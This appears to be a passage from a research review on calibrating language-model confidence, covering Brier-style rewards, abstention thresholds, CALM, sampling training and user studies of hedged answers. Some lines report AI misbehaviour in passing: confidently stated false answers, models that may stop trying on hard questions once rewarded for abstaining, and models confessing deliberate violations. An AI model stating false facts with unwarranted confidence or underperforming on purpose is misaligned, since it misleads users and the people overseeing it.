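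As a side effect, the average response on HotpotQA grew from 92 tokens to 249, mostly because the model discussed its uncertainty. Telling it to skip this cut the average to 113 tokens and still left an ECE of 0.09. Damani and colleagues also tried having the model imitate examples of good uncertainty analysis before training it on mathematics. Its accuracy in other domains then fell to 43.8 percent, because it often worked out the right answer but put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8 percent.

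Adding the Brier penalty did not reduce the model's false answers on SimpleQA. After HotpotQA training, about 88 percent of its answers were wrong, whether it was rewarded for correctness alone or with the Brier penalty included. The expected reward with the penalty, p², is never negative, so a model gains nothing by withholding a guess for zero points. Asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the model trained for correctness alone named the wrong person with 100 percent confidence. The model trained with the Brier penalty named a different wrong person with 25 percent confidence, which usefully warns the reader that the answer may be false.

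### From confidence to abstention

A model's confidence can reduce false answers only if it affects whether the model answers. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train this behaviour directly. They started with the threshold rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For each training question, they picked a random threshold t, stated the rule in the prompt and rewarded the model accordingly.

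This training failed. The model, Qwen3-4B, gave fewer false answers as training went on, but how often it abstained hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. It abstained too often at a threshold of 0 and was still overconfident at a threshold of 1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise from varying the threshold. The size of the penalties may also have contributed, since a mistake loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 but 99 points at 0.99.

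GPT-4o shows a similar weakness without any such training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the model's own confidence predicted its abstentions far better than the threshold it was told to use. When it was 80 percent confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46 percent, although it should always have answered because its confidence was above the threshold.

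Wu and colleagues then separated the two tasks. The model always answers and prints a confidence q, and a program withholds the answer if q is below t. The reward is the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. It is easiest to calculate with the version of the rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. The program shows the answer at every threshold below q, which earns q × c on average, and collects the credit for abstaining at every threshold above q:

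average score = q × c + (1 − q²)/2

This is half the reward that Damani and colleagues used, plus a constant of one half, so the same behaviour maximises both. Training a model to state calibrated confidence therefore prepares it for every threshold, and a user can choose one later without retraining it.

After training on mathematics problems, the model was tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, for which it had no special training. In the table, calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE. A choice is good if the model answers correctly or withholds an answer that would have been wrong.

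| Test and model | Accuracy without abstaining | Calibration error | AUROC | Good choices at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME: Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 38.8% |
| BeyondAIME: Qwen3-4B, Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 78.2% |
| BeyondAIME: GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 71.8% |
| SimpleQA: Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 | 14.2% |
| SimpleQA: Qwen3-4B, Brier reward | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 | 54.0% |
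| SimpleQA: GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 | 72.9% |

On BeyondAIME, the reward did what its designers intended. The published scores put limits on how often the model gave a wrong answer or abstained at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | at most 21.8% | at least 38.7% |
| 1 | 0% | at least 60.5% |

At a threshold of 0.5, at least 64 percent of the answers given by the model rewarded for calibration were right, so it met the standard for behavioural calibration at that level. The model trained for correctness alone made good choices about whether to answer only slightly more often than if it had answered every problem.

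Wu and colleagues measure hallucination by the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. Their small model's ratio rose from about 0.65 to 1.5, while GPT-5's rose from about 2.1 to 2.6. They emphasise that the small model gained more, but the gain compares each model only with its own starting ratio, and GPT-5 still gave more right answers for every wrong one.

On SimpleQA the results are much weaker. At a threshold of 0.5, the trained model still answered 40 to 46 percent of all questions wrongly, and at most one in nine of the answers it gave was right, whereas behavioural calibration requires at least half. Its calibration error was on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, at 0.45, but worse than Grok 4's, at 0.31, although Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both. They conclude that calibration is a skill that carries over to subjects a model knows little about. The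 improvement in AUROC partly supports this, because the model got better at ranking its factual answers, but its probabilities remained far too high.

A developer can also reward abstention. Damani and colleagues tried giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50 percent confident. When they told the resulting model to answer every question, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, probably because it had only had to learn whether each answer was more than 50 percent likely to be right. They also suspect that a model which learns to abstain on hard questions may stop trying to solve them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the size of the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.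 But the developer has to choose that trade-off before training.

*CalibraRL* (2026) applies the idea to a model that answers from supplied documents and may abstain. It uses the average probability of a response's tokens as the model's confidence, which requires no extra prompt or samples. Damani and colleagues tested a similar measure on their model trained for correctness alone. The measure ranked HotpotQA answers well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36. A model that reasons first has usually settled on an answer before writing it, so the answer's tokens have high probabilities even if the reasoning was doubtful.

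### Changing the answer probabilities

The methods described so far train a model to print a number next to its answer. Jin and colleagues instead adjust the probabilities the model uses to generate the answer. Their method, CALM (August 2026), replaces the single temperature, which often fails on new datasets, with a separate temperature τ and a shift l, up or down, for each token in the vocabulary. The model's score z for a token becomes z/τ + l.

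The method is "bilevel" because it solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to train the model to give correct answers while the adjustments stay fixed. The outer problem is to find adjustments that maximise the entropy of the resulting model's probabilities on held-out questions, which means spreading them as evenly as possible. This step does not use the correct answers. The outer problem makes the model less confident, and the inner problem stops it from losing too much accuracy. Solving the inner problem completely at every step would take far too much computation, so Jin and colleagues approximate the solution with a few training steps each time.

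They tested CALM on four open, preference-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Temperature scaling, one of the comparison methods, leaves the model unchanged. Label smoothing trains a model to assign the right answer a probability slightly below 100 percent, and calibration-aware fine-tuning adds a calibration objective to the training loss. The figures below are averages over the four models.

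| Method | ECE on multiple choice, unfamiliar domain | Accuracy on the same test | ECE on multiple choice, familiar domain | ECE on short free-text answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.171 | 57.8% | – | 0.085 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.170 | 57.8% | 0.042 | – |
| Label smoothing | – | – | 0.089 | 0.646 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.183 | 54.5% | 0.241 | 0.111 |
| CALM | 0.078 | 55.0% | 0.138 | 0.067 |

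In the free-text test, the models trained on one set of factual questions and answered another. CALM had the lowest average error on unfamiliar material, but temperature scaling was much better when the developer could fit it to questions like those in the test. A developer who knows what users will ask may therefore not need the more complicated method.

Despite its gains, CALM lowered the Mistral model's accuracy on the unfamiliar multiple-choice test from 59.8 to 51.6 percent, and the Llama model lost almost 6 percentage points on a set of general language tests. The results for these two models also varied noticeably between training runs. A more basic limitation is that maximising entropy improves calibration only if the model is overconfident. It would make an underconfident model, such as a base model that reasons before it answers, even less confident.

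Jin and colleagues measure confidence on free-text questions by agreement among samples, so a calibrated model has to vary its answers when it is uncertain. A program that draws many samples can detect this uncertainty from the variation, but a user who sees only one sample may get a less likely answer. A model that prints its confidence can instead give its best answer every time and still show that it is uncertain.

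### Training models to sample faithfully

Users sometimes want a model's answers to vary. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to produce random outputs with the right frequencies. Language models are poor at this. When asked repeatedly for a random city, for example, they tend to name the same few.

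Baldelli and colleagues compared two ways to train models to give one random number from a distribution named in the prompt, such as a bell curve with a given mean and width. The first computes the correct probability of each next token and trains the model to match it. If the numbers 17, 18 and 25 should have probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 percent, the first digit should be 1 half the time, and after a 1 the next digit should be 7 in 40 percent of cases and 8 in 60 percent. The second draws many numbers from the distribution and trains the model to reproduce them. Both worked about equally well. For most models, the samples' distance from the target distribution fell by a factor of two to four, even for types of distribution absent from training.

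The skill carried over to ordinary language. Training Qwen3-14B with the first method raised its share of distinct answers from 11 to 49 percent when it was asked 100 times each for a random name, city, food and similar things. Eight of the 12 models gave more varied answers after training with either method.

This sense of calibration is very different from the one that Damani and colleagues and Wu and colleagues reward, and for factual questions the two aims conflict. Suppose a model gives well-calibrated probabilities of 70 percent that someone was born in 1950, 20 percent for 1951 and 10 percent for 1952. A model trained with the Brier penalty should answer 1950 and print a confidence of 70 percent, and a program should withhold the answer if the user has set a threshold of 75 percent. A model that instead sampled its answer from these probabilities would answer 1951 one time in five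 and 1952 one time in ten, so it would be right only 54 percent of the time instead of 70.

A model's confidence should match how often its answers are true, and a user who knows that confidence can avoid the doubtful answers. A sampler's outputs should match a set of frequencies, so it must also produce unlikely outputs. This does no harm when the task is to name random cities, since any real city is a valid answer. In Kalai and Vempala's theorem, the same behaviour leads to false statements about arbitrary facts.

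Baldelli and colleagues distinguish their kind of calibration from a model's uncertainty about facts, and they don't recommend sampling answers to factual questions. Their experiments don't show whether the training makes models hallucinate more. Scores on a 100-question version of TruthfulQA hardly changed, but the models always chose the most probable token in that test, which would hide any extra falsehoods that came from sampling more widely.

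The clearest side effect was a substantial drop in scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems, possibly because the models had practised giving short answers without reasoning. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave more varied responses, but they scored lower on the benchmark's measure of usefulness. Smaller models tended to lose more of their general ability, while a few larger models improved.

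A model could in principle learn both skills, since a request for a random city is easy to tell apart from a question about a birthday. None of these groups trained one model to do both.

### Longer answers

Nearly all the evidence that training improves calibration comes from answers of a few words or a single number. A biography or a report contains many claims, and a reader can't tell which of them to doubt from a single confidence score for the whole text.

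Wu and colleagues moved towards longer answers by having their model write out a mathematical solution and print a confidence for each step. The program highlights doubtful steps instead of deleting them, because a solution with gaps is hard to follow. The training data recorded only whether the final result was right, so the researchers had to combine the step confidences into one number before applying the Brier reward.

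Multiplying the confidences of the steps can hide overconfidence, although it seems natural because a solution is right if every step is. If a wrong solution has ten steps, each with a confidence of 80 percent, the product is only 11 percent, which is suitably low even though the model is overconfident about most of the steps. Taking the lowest confidence instead gives 11 percent only if at least one step has that confidence, which encourages the model to identify the weakest step.

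Using the lowest confidence worked better than multiplication. With GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 before training to 0.79, and the calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.26. The share of correct steps fell from 56 to 54 percent. With multiplication, the AUROC was 0.74, the calibration error 0.31 and the share of correct steps 50 percent.

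Confidence estimates also came from the critic, a part of the training system that predicts whether the model will succeed. These estimates had been the best calibrated for whole answers on BeyondAIME, but they didn't work for individual steps. They fell when the model detected a contradiction, not at the earlier mistake that had caused it.

These results may not carry over to factual writing. A program can check the final answer of a mathematical solution, and a mistake in any step will often make that answer wrong. A biography has no final answer to check. If it gives a false birthday, it can still give the right profession and home town, so a developer would probably have to check the claims one by one to reward calibrated confidence in each.

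## What abstaining costs and how people read expressed doubt

When a program withholds a model's doubtful answers, it also withholds some right ones. The number depends on the model's discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a well-calibrated model can be poor at this. A developer who finds the loss too great can instead show the doubtful answers with a statement of how doubtful each one is, but readers may still believe the false ones.

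### The right answers lost

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a well-calibrated model that answers every question and gets 25 percent wrong. To reduce its wrong answers to 5 percent of all questions by abstaining, the model has to discard 52 percent of its right answers.

They simulated this model rather than measuring a real one. They drew confidence scores for 25,000 imaginary answers from two overlapping distributions, one for right answers and a generally lower one for wrong answers. They chose the distributions' shapes to resemble the confidence levels that Nakkiran and colleagues had measured. Then they corrected the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that miscalibration couldn't explain the loss. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71.

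A smaller example shows how abstaining can discard right answers. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, get 750 right and are perfectly calibrated, and a developer wants at most 50 wrong answers from each. One, the middling model, gives most of its answers 60 or 80 percent confidence. The other, the sharp model, always gives either very high or very low confidence.

| Model and confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
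|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling, 95% | 200 | 190 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Middling, 80% | 400 | 320 | 80 | 160 | 40 |
| Middling, 60% | 400 | 240 | 160 | 240 | 160 |
| Sharp, 96% | 750 | 720 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp, 12% | 250 | 30 | 220 | 30 | 220 |

With the middling model, the developer can show every answer at 95 percent confidence and half of those at 80 percent. This removes 200 wrong answers but also 400 of the 750 right ones, or 53 percent, compared with only 4 percent for the sharp model. A third model that gave every answer a confidence of 75 percent would also be perfectly calibrated, but she would have to withhold four-fifths of its answers at random and so lose four-fifths of the right ones.

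The 5 percent target is a share of all questions, which makes it less strict than it sounds. After abstaining, the simulated model answers 36 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly, so about one in eight of the answers it gives is false. A user might reasonably want no more than one in twenty. Based on the distributions that Yona and colleagues published, the model would then have to discard about 97 percent of its right answers. That figure depends heavily on the shape of the distributions near full confidence, where the simulation is probably least reliable, but the share of right answers discarded clearly rises steeply as the target gets stricter.

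In studies of realistic factual questions, Yona and colleagues found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.85, a model that abstained enough to cut its errors from 25 to 5 percent would still withhold about 28 percent of its right answers. That share falls below 5 percent only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on Gemini 3 Pro removed about two-thirds of its wrong answers on SimpleQA and only about one in seven of its right answers. The simulated model in the main example would lose 38 percent of its right answers for the same proportional cut in errors. But the consistency check can't catch errors that the model repeats.

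Yona and colleagues conjecture that poor discrimination is hard to fix. They argue that models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at distinguishing what they have learned from what they haven't. As evidence, they cite attempts to detect truth or falsehood from a model's internal activity, which work poorly on new kinds of question, and an experiment in which models learned to confess to deliberate violations but not to factual errors. They also plot results from a revised version of SimpleQA, on which no model was both highly accurate and rarely wrong.

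The last point is already weaker than it was in May 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon has since answered more than half the questions on a different hard test correctly and made few errors, although nobody outside Google knows how many right answers it withheld. Yona and colleagues also acknowledge a direct rival to the conjecture, which is that models may represent truth internally in a way that researchers haven't yet learned to read. They reply that such a signal would have to cover the whole range of rare facts, and they doubt that it does.

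### Answering and expressing doubt

Their alternative is for the model to answer in words that match its confidence. Take 100 answers with a calibrated confidence of 60 percent. If the model abstains on all of them, the user loses 60 right answers. If it hedges them instead, the user gets those 60 along with 40 false ones, all marked as doubtful.

Yona and colleagues call this faithful uncertainty and define it by comparing two numbers. The model's confidence in a claim is the share of its repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. The decisiveness of the wording is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the strength of the wording alone, which in practice another language model estimates. Averaged over the claims in a response,

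faithfulness = 1 − average of | decisiveness − confidence |

Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers give 1961 as a woman's birth year. If the model writes "She was born in 1961" and a reader would take that as 95 percent certain, its faithfulness score is 0.65. If it writes "I think it was 1961, but I'm not certain" and a reader would take that as 65 percent certain, the score is 0.95. On a version of the score that weights every level of confidence equally, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence gets 0.5. Leading models typically get between 0.5 and 0.7.

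This goal is attractive because a model can meet it without knowing which of its answers are true, since its stated confidence has to match only its own internal state. But this also means that a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly faithful when it states that answer with full confidence. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes and say that only more knowledge can remove them. Post-training tends to make this problem worse by making a model's answers more consistent. Yona and colleagues list preserving the base model's uncertainty through post-training as an open problem.

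They also propose calling only confident errors hallucinations, so that a suitably hedged error counts as a hypothesis. Some of the promised reduction in hallucination comes from this change of definition. The hedged statement is still false, and whether it does less harm depends on how readers respond to the hedge.

Hedging is also much more useful for some questions than for others. For a stranger's birthday, "I don't know" tells the user as much as a hedged guess would, and abstaining loses almost no right answers. The argument for hedging applies to answers with a middling chance of being right, where abstaining would also lose many right answers.

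Training a model to hedge is also difficult. Developers would normally use examples of hedged responses, but whether a hedge is right depends on what the model has learned so far, and further training changes that. An example that says "I'm not sure" about a fact the model has since learned trains it to express doubt even when its confidence is high. The model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Its hedges would then appear to reflect its confidence without depending on it.

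### Whether a hedged falsehood still misleads

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how readers respond to hedges in a preregistered experiment with 404 people in the United States. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search assistant, which were based on real answers from Copilot in Bing and were wrong on four of the eight questions. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me that...") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems like..."). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

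| Group | Participants | Gave the assistant's answer | Answered correctly | Desire to use the assistant (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| Plain answers | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges made people agree with the assistant less often and answer correctly more often, and both effects were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but those could have been due to chance.

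Hedged falsehoods still misled people. When the assistant was wrong and hedged in the first person, 52.0 percent of participants' answers were correct, compared with 64.7 percent in the group without AI. Unhedged falsehoods misled people much more, with only 33.0 percent of answers correct in the group that never saw hedges. Part of the improvement came from general wariness. Among people who had seen some first-person hedges, 43.6 percent of answers were correct when the assistant was wrong and didn't hedge.

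Compared with having no AI, a plain answer raised readers' accuracy by 10.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. By this estimate, the assistant would have to be right more than about three times as often as it was wrong to improve readers' accuracy overall.

| What participants saw | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when it was wrong | Break-even accuracy for the assistant |
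|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |
| Plain answer | 88.5% | 33.0% | 75% |
| Answer with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% | 53% |
| Answer with an impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% | 76% |

On this estimate, an answer with a first-person hedge is worth giving even if it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, while an answer without a hedge should be about 75 percent likely to be right. The impersonal hedge doesn't lower that threshold, because it also made people less likely to accept right answers. These thresholds are rough, because they rest on four questions of each kind and on an analysis that Kim and colleagues label exploratory. People would also probably treat an assistant differently if it were usually right.

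The effects of abstaining also depend on what people do when they get no answer. About 93 percent of the answers in the group without AI drew on the participant's own internet search, compared with 19 percent in the group with plain answers, which also finished each question faster (1.57 minutes against 2.13). When a search will settle the matter, abstaining does a user little harm, and a confident wrong answer is especially harmful because it stops people from searching.

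### What people infer from wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence with readers' confidence in the models' answers. The 301 American participants each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o had answered short trivia questions. The researchers measured the models' confidence by the probability of the answer letter or by P(True).

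The 122 participants who read ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was about 0.59 or 0.60 for each of the three models, while the models' own confidence had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations therefore failed to convey information about reliability that was available in the models' confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much.

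The other 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in expressed confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the expression of confidence.

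Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where it already did, such as when a reader saw "I am not sure" on an answer with low model confidence. In these cases readers were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a simulation from existing ratings, and no participant used an assistant that always worded its answers this way.

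However, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not change how accurately participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Besides the model's answer, they had only their own knowledge to use. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39 percent of the time. Expressed doubt probably helped Kim and colleagues' participants because they could look for a better answer.

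The exact words can matter a great deal. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on answers to trivia questions that began in different ways:

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
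| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage in their list is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase. The smaller differences may therefore be noise, but the large ones aren't. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" almost eliminated reliance here, while Kim and colleagues' participants still agreed with 73 percent of the answers that carried a first-person hedge. Agreement is a looser measure than reliance, since people can reach the same answer on their own. But those participants also read a full answer with links after the hedge, and Steyvers and colleagues' result on length suggests that a long, fluent explanation can undo much of the effect of an opening hedge.

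### Leaving out the doubtful part

An assistant writing several sentences can also leave out doubtful details or make them vaguer, and keep the rest. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this at IBM with 148 people who each completed four question-answering tasks. Some saw an unaltered AI-generated biography, and others saw one with either the doubtful or the reliable parts highlighted. Of two further versions, one replaced the doubtful parts with a mark showing that text was missing, and the other made them vaguer, for example by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s".

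People trusted answers with the doubtful parts removed or blurred more than the other versions, and thought them just as good. Vagueness is useful when a model has middling confidence. If its confidence is split between 1950, 1951 and 1952 for someone's birth year, it can say "the early 1950s" with full confidence.

In the experiment, human annotators decided which details were false, and the researchers checked the vaguer wording by hand. A real assistant would have to rely on its own confidence, so it would also make many true details vague and leave some false ones unchanged. The study shows that people don't mind losing false details, but not how they would react to losing half of the true ones.

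### Whether users would leave

Wei Xing argued in *The Conversation* in 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that often said it didn't know. If he is right, a company whose assistant often abstained would lose customers to one whose assistant guessed, even if benchmarks rewarded abstaining.

Kim and colleagues' experiment offers the best support for him. The group that saw first-person hedges was less keen to use the assistant than the group that saw plain answers, even though it answered more questions correctly. One participant complained that the assistant was so non-committal that they couldn't trust it. People may therefore dislike the hedges that protect them from errors. Yona and colleagues likewise say that companies are often unwilling to give up so many right answers.

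But the same experiment counts against a simple version of the argument, because impersonal hedges didn't reduce people's desire to use the assistant, and neither kind of hedge changed how trustworthy they said it was. The assistant hedged on half its answers at random, so people saw it express doubt about correct answers. Do and Geyer's participants trusted an assistant more when it left out doubtful material. Yona and colleagues add that a hedge can apply to just one date or one line of code, which should annoy users less than doubt about a whole response.

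How often an assistant would have to abstain depends on what people ask it. The small GPT-5 model abstained on about half of the questions in SimpleQA, but those were chosen to be hard, and most everyday requests are easier or don't ask for a fact at all. None of the reader studies tested outright refusals, and none followed people long enough to see whether they stopped using a system. Xing's prediction is plausible for an assistant that abstains often and clumsily, but it hasn't been tested for one that abstains only when it has little to offer.

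### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers, because any penalty for a wrong answer is consistent with it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, a penalty of 0.1 points means the model should answer whenever it is more than 9 percent sure, while a penalty of 9 points raises that threshold to 90 percent.

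Users and the companies that build on OpenAI's models can also change some of these defaults. The commentator thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the February 2025 edition's instruction to express uncertainty as a guideline, which is a kind of default they can override. A medical service could ask for more caution and a quiz app for none. This flexibility is sensible because the harm from an error differs between the two, but the people choosing may not know how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The document is also a goal that OpenAI's systems don't yet fully meet. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, say that OpenAI is still adjusting its systems towards it.

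Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that, as part of being honest, Claude should have calibrated uncertainty, acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This is close to what Yona and colleagues mean by faithful uncertainty, and it clearly forbids stating a guess as a fact. But a model that is 60 percent sure can comply either by giving a hedged answer or by explaining that it isn't sure enough to give one.

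Design guidance from Microsoft, where most of Kim's co-authors worked, recommends first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." to stop people from relying on AI too much. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with the system's users.
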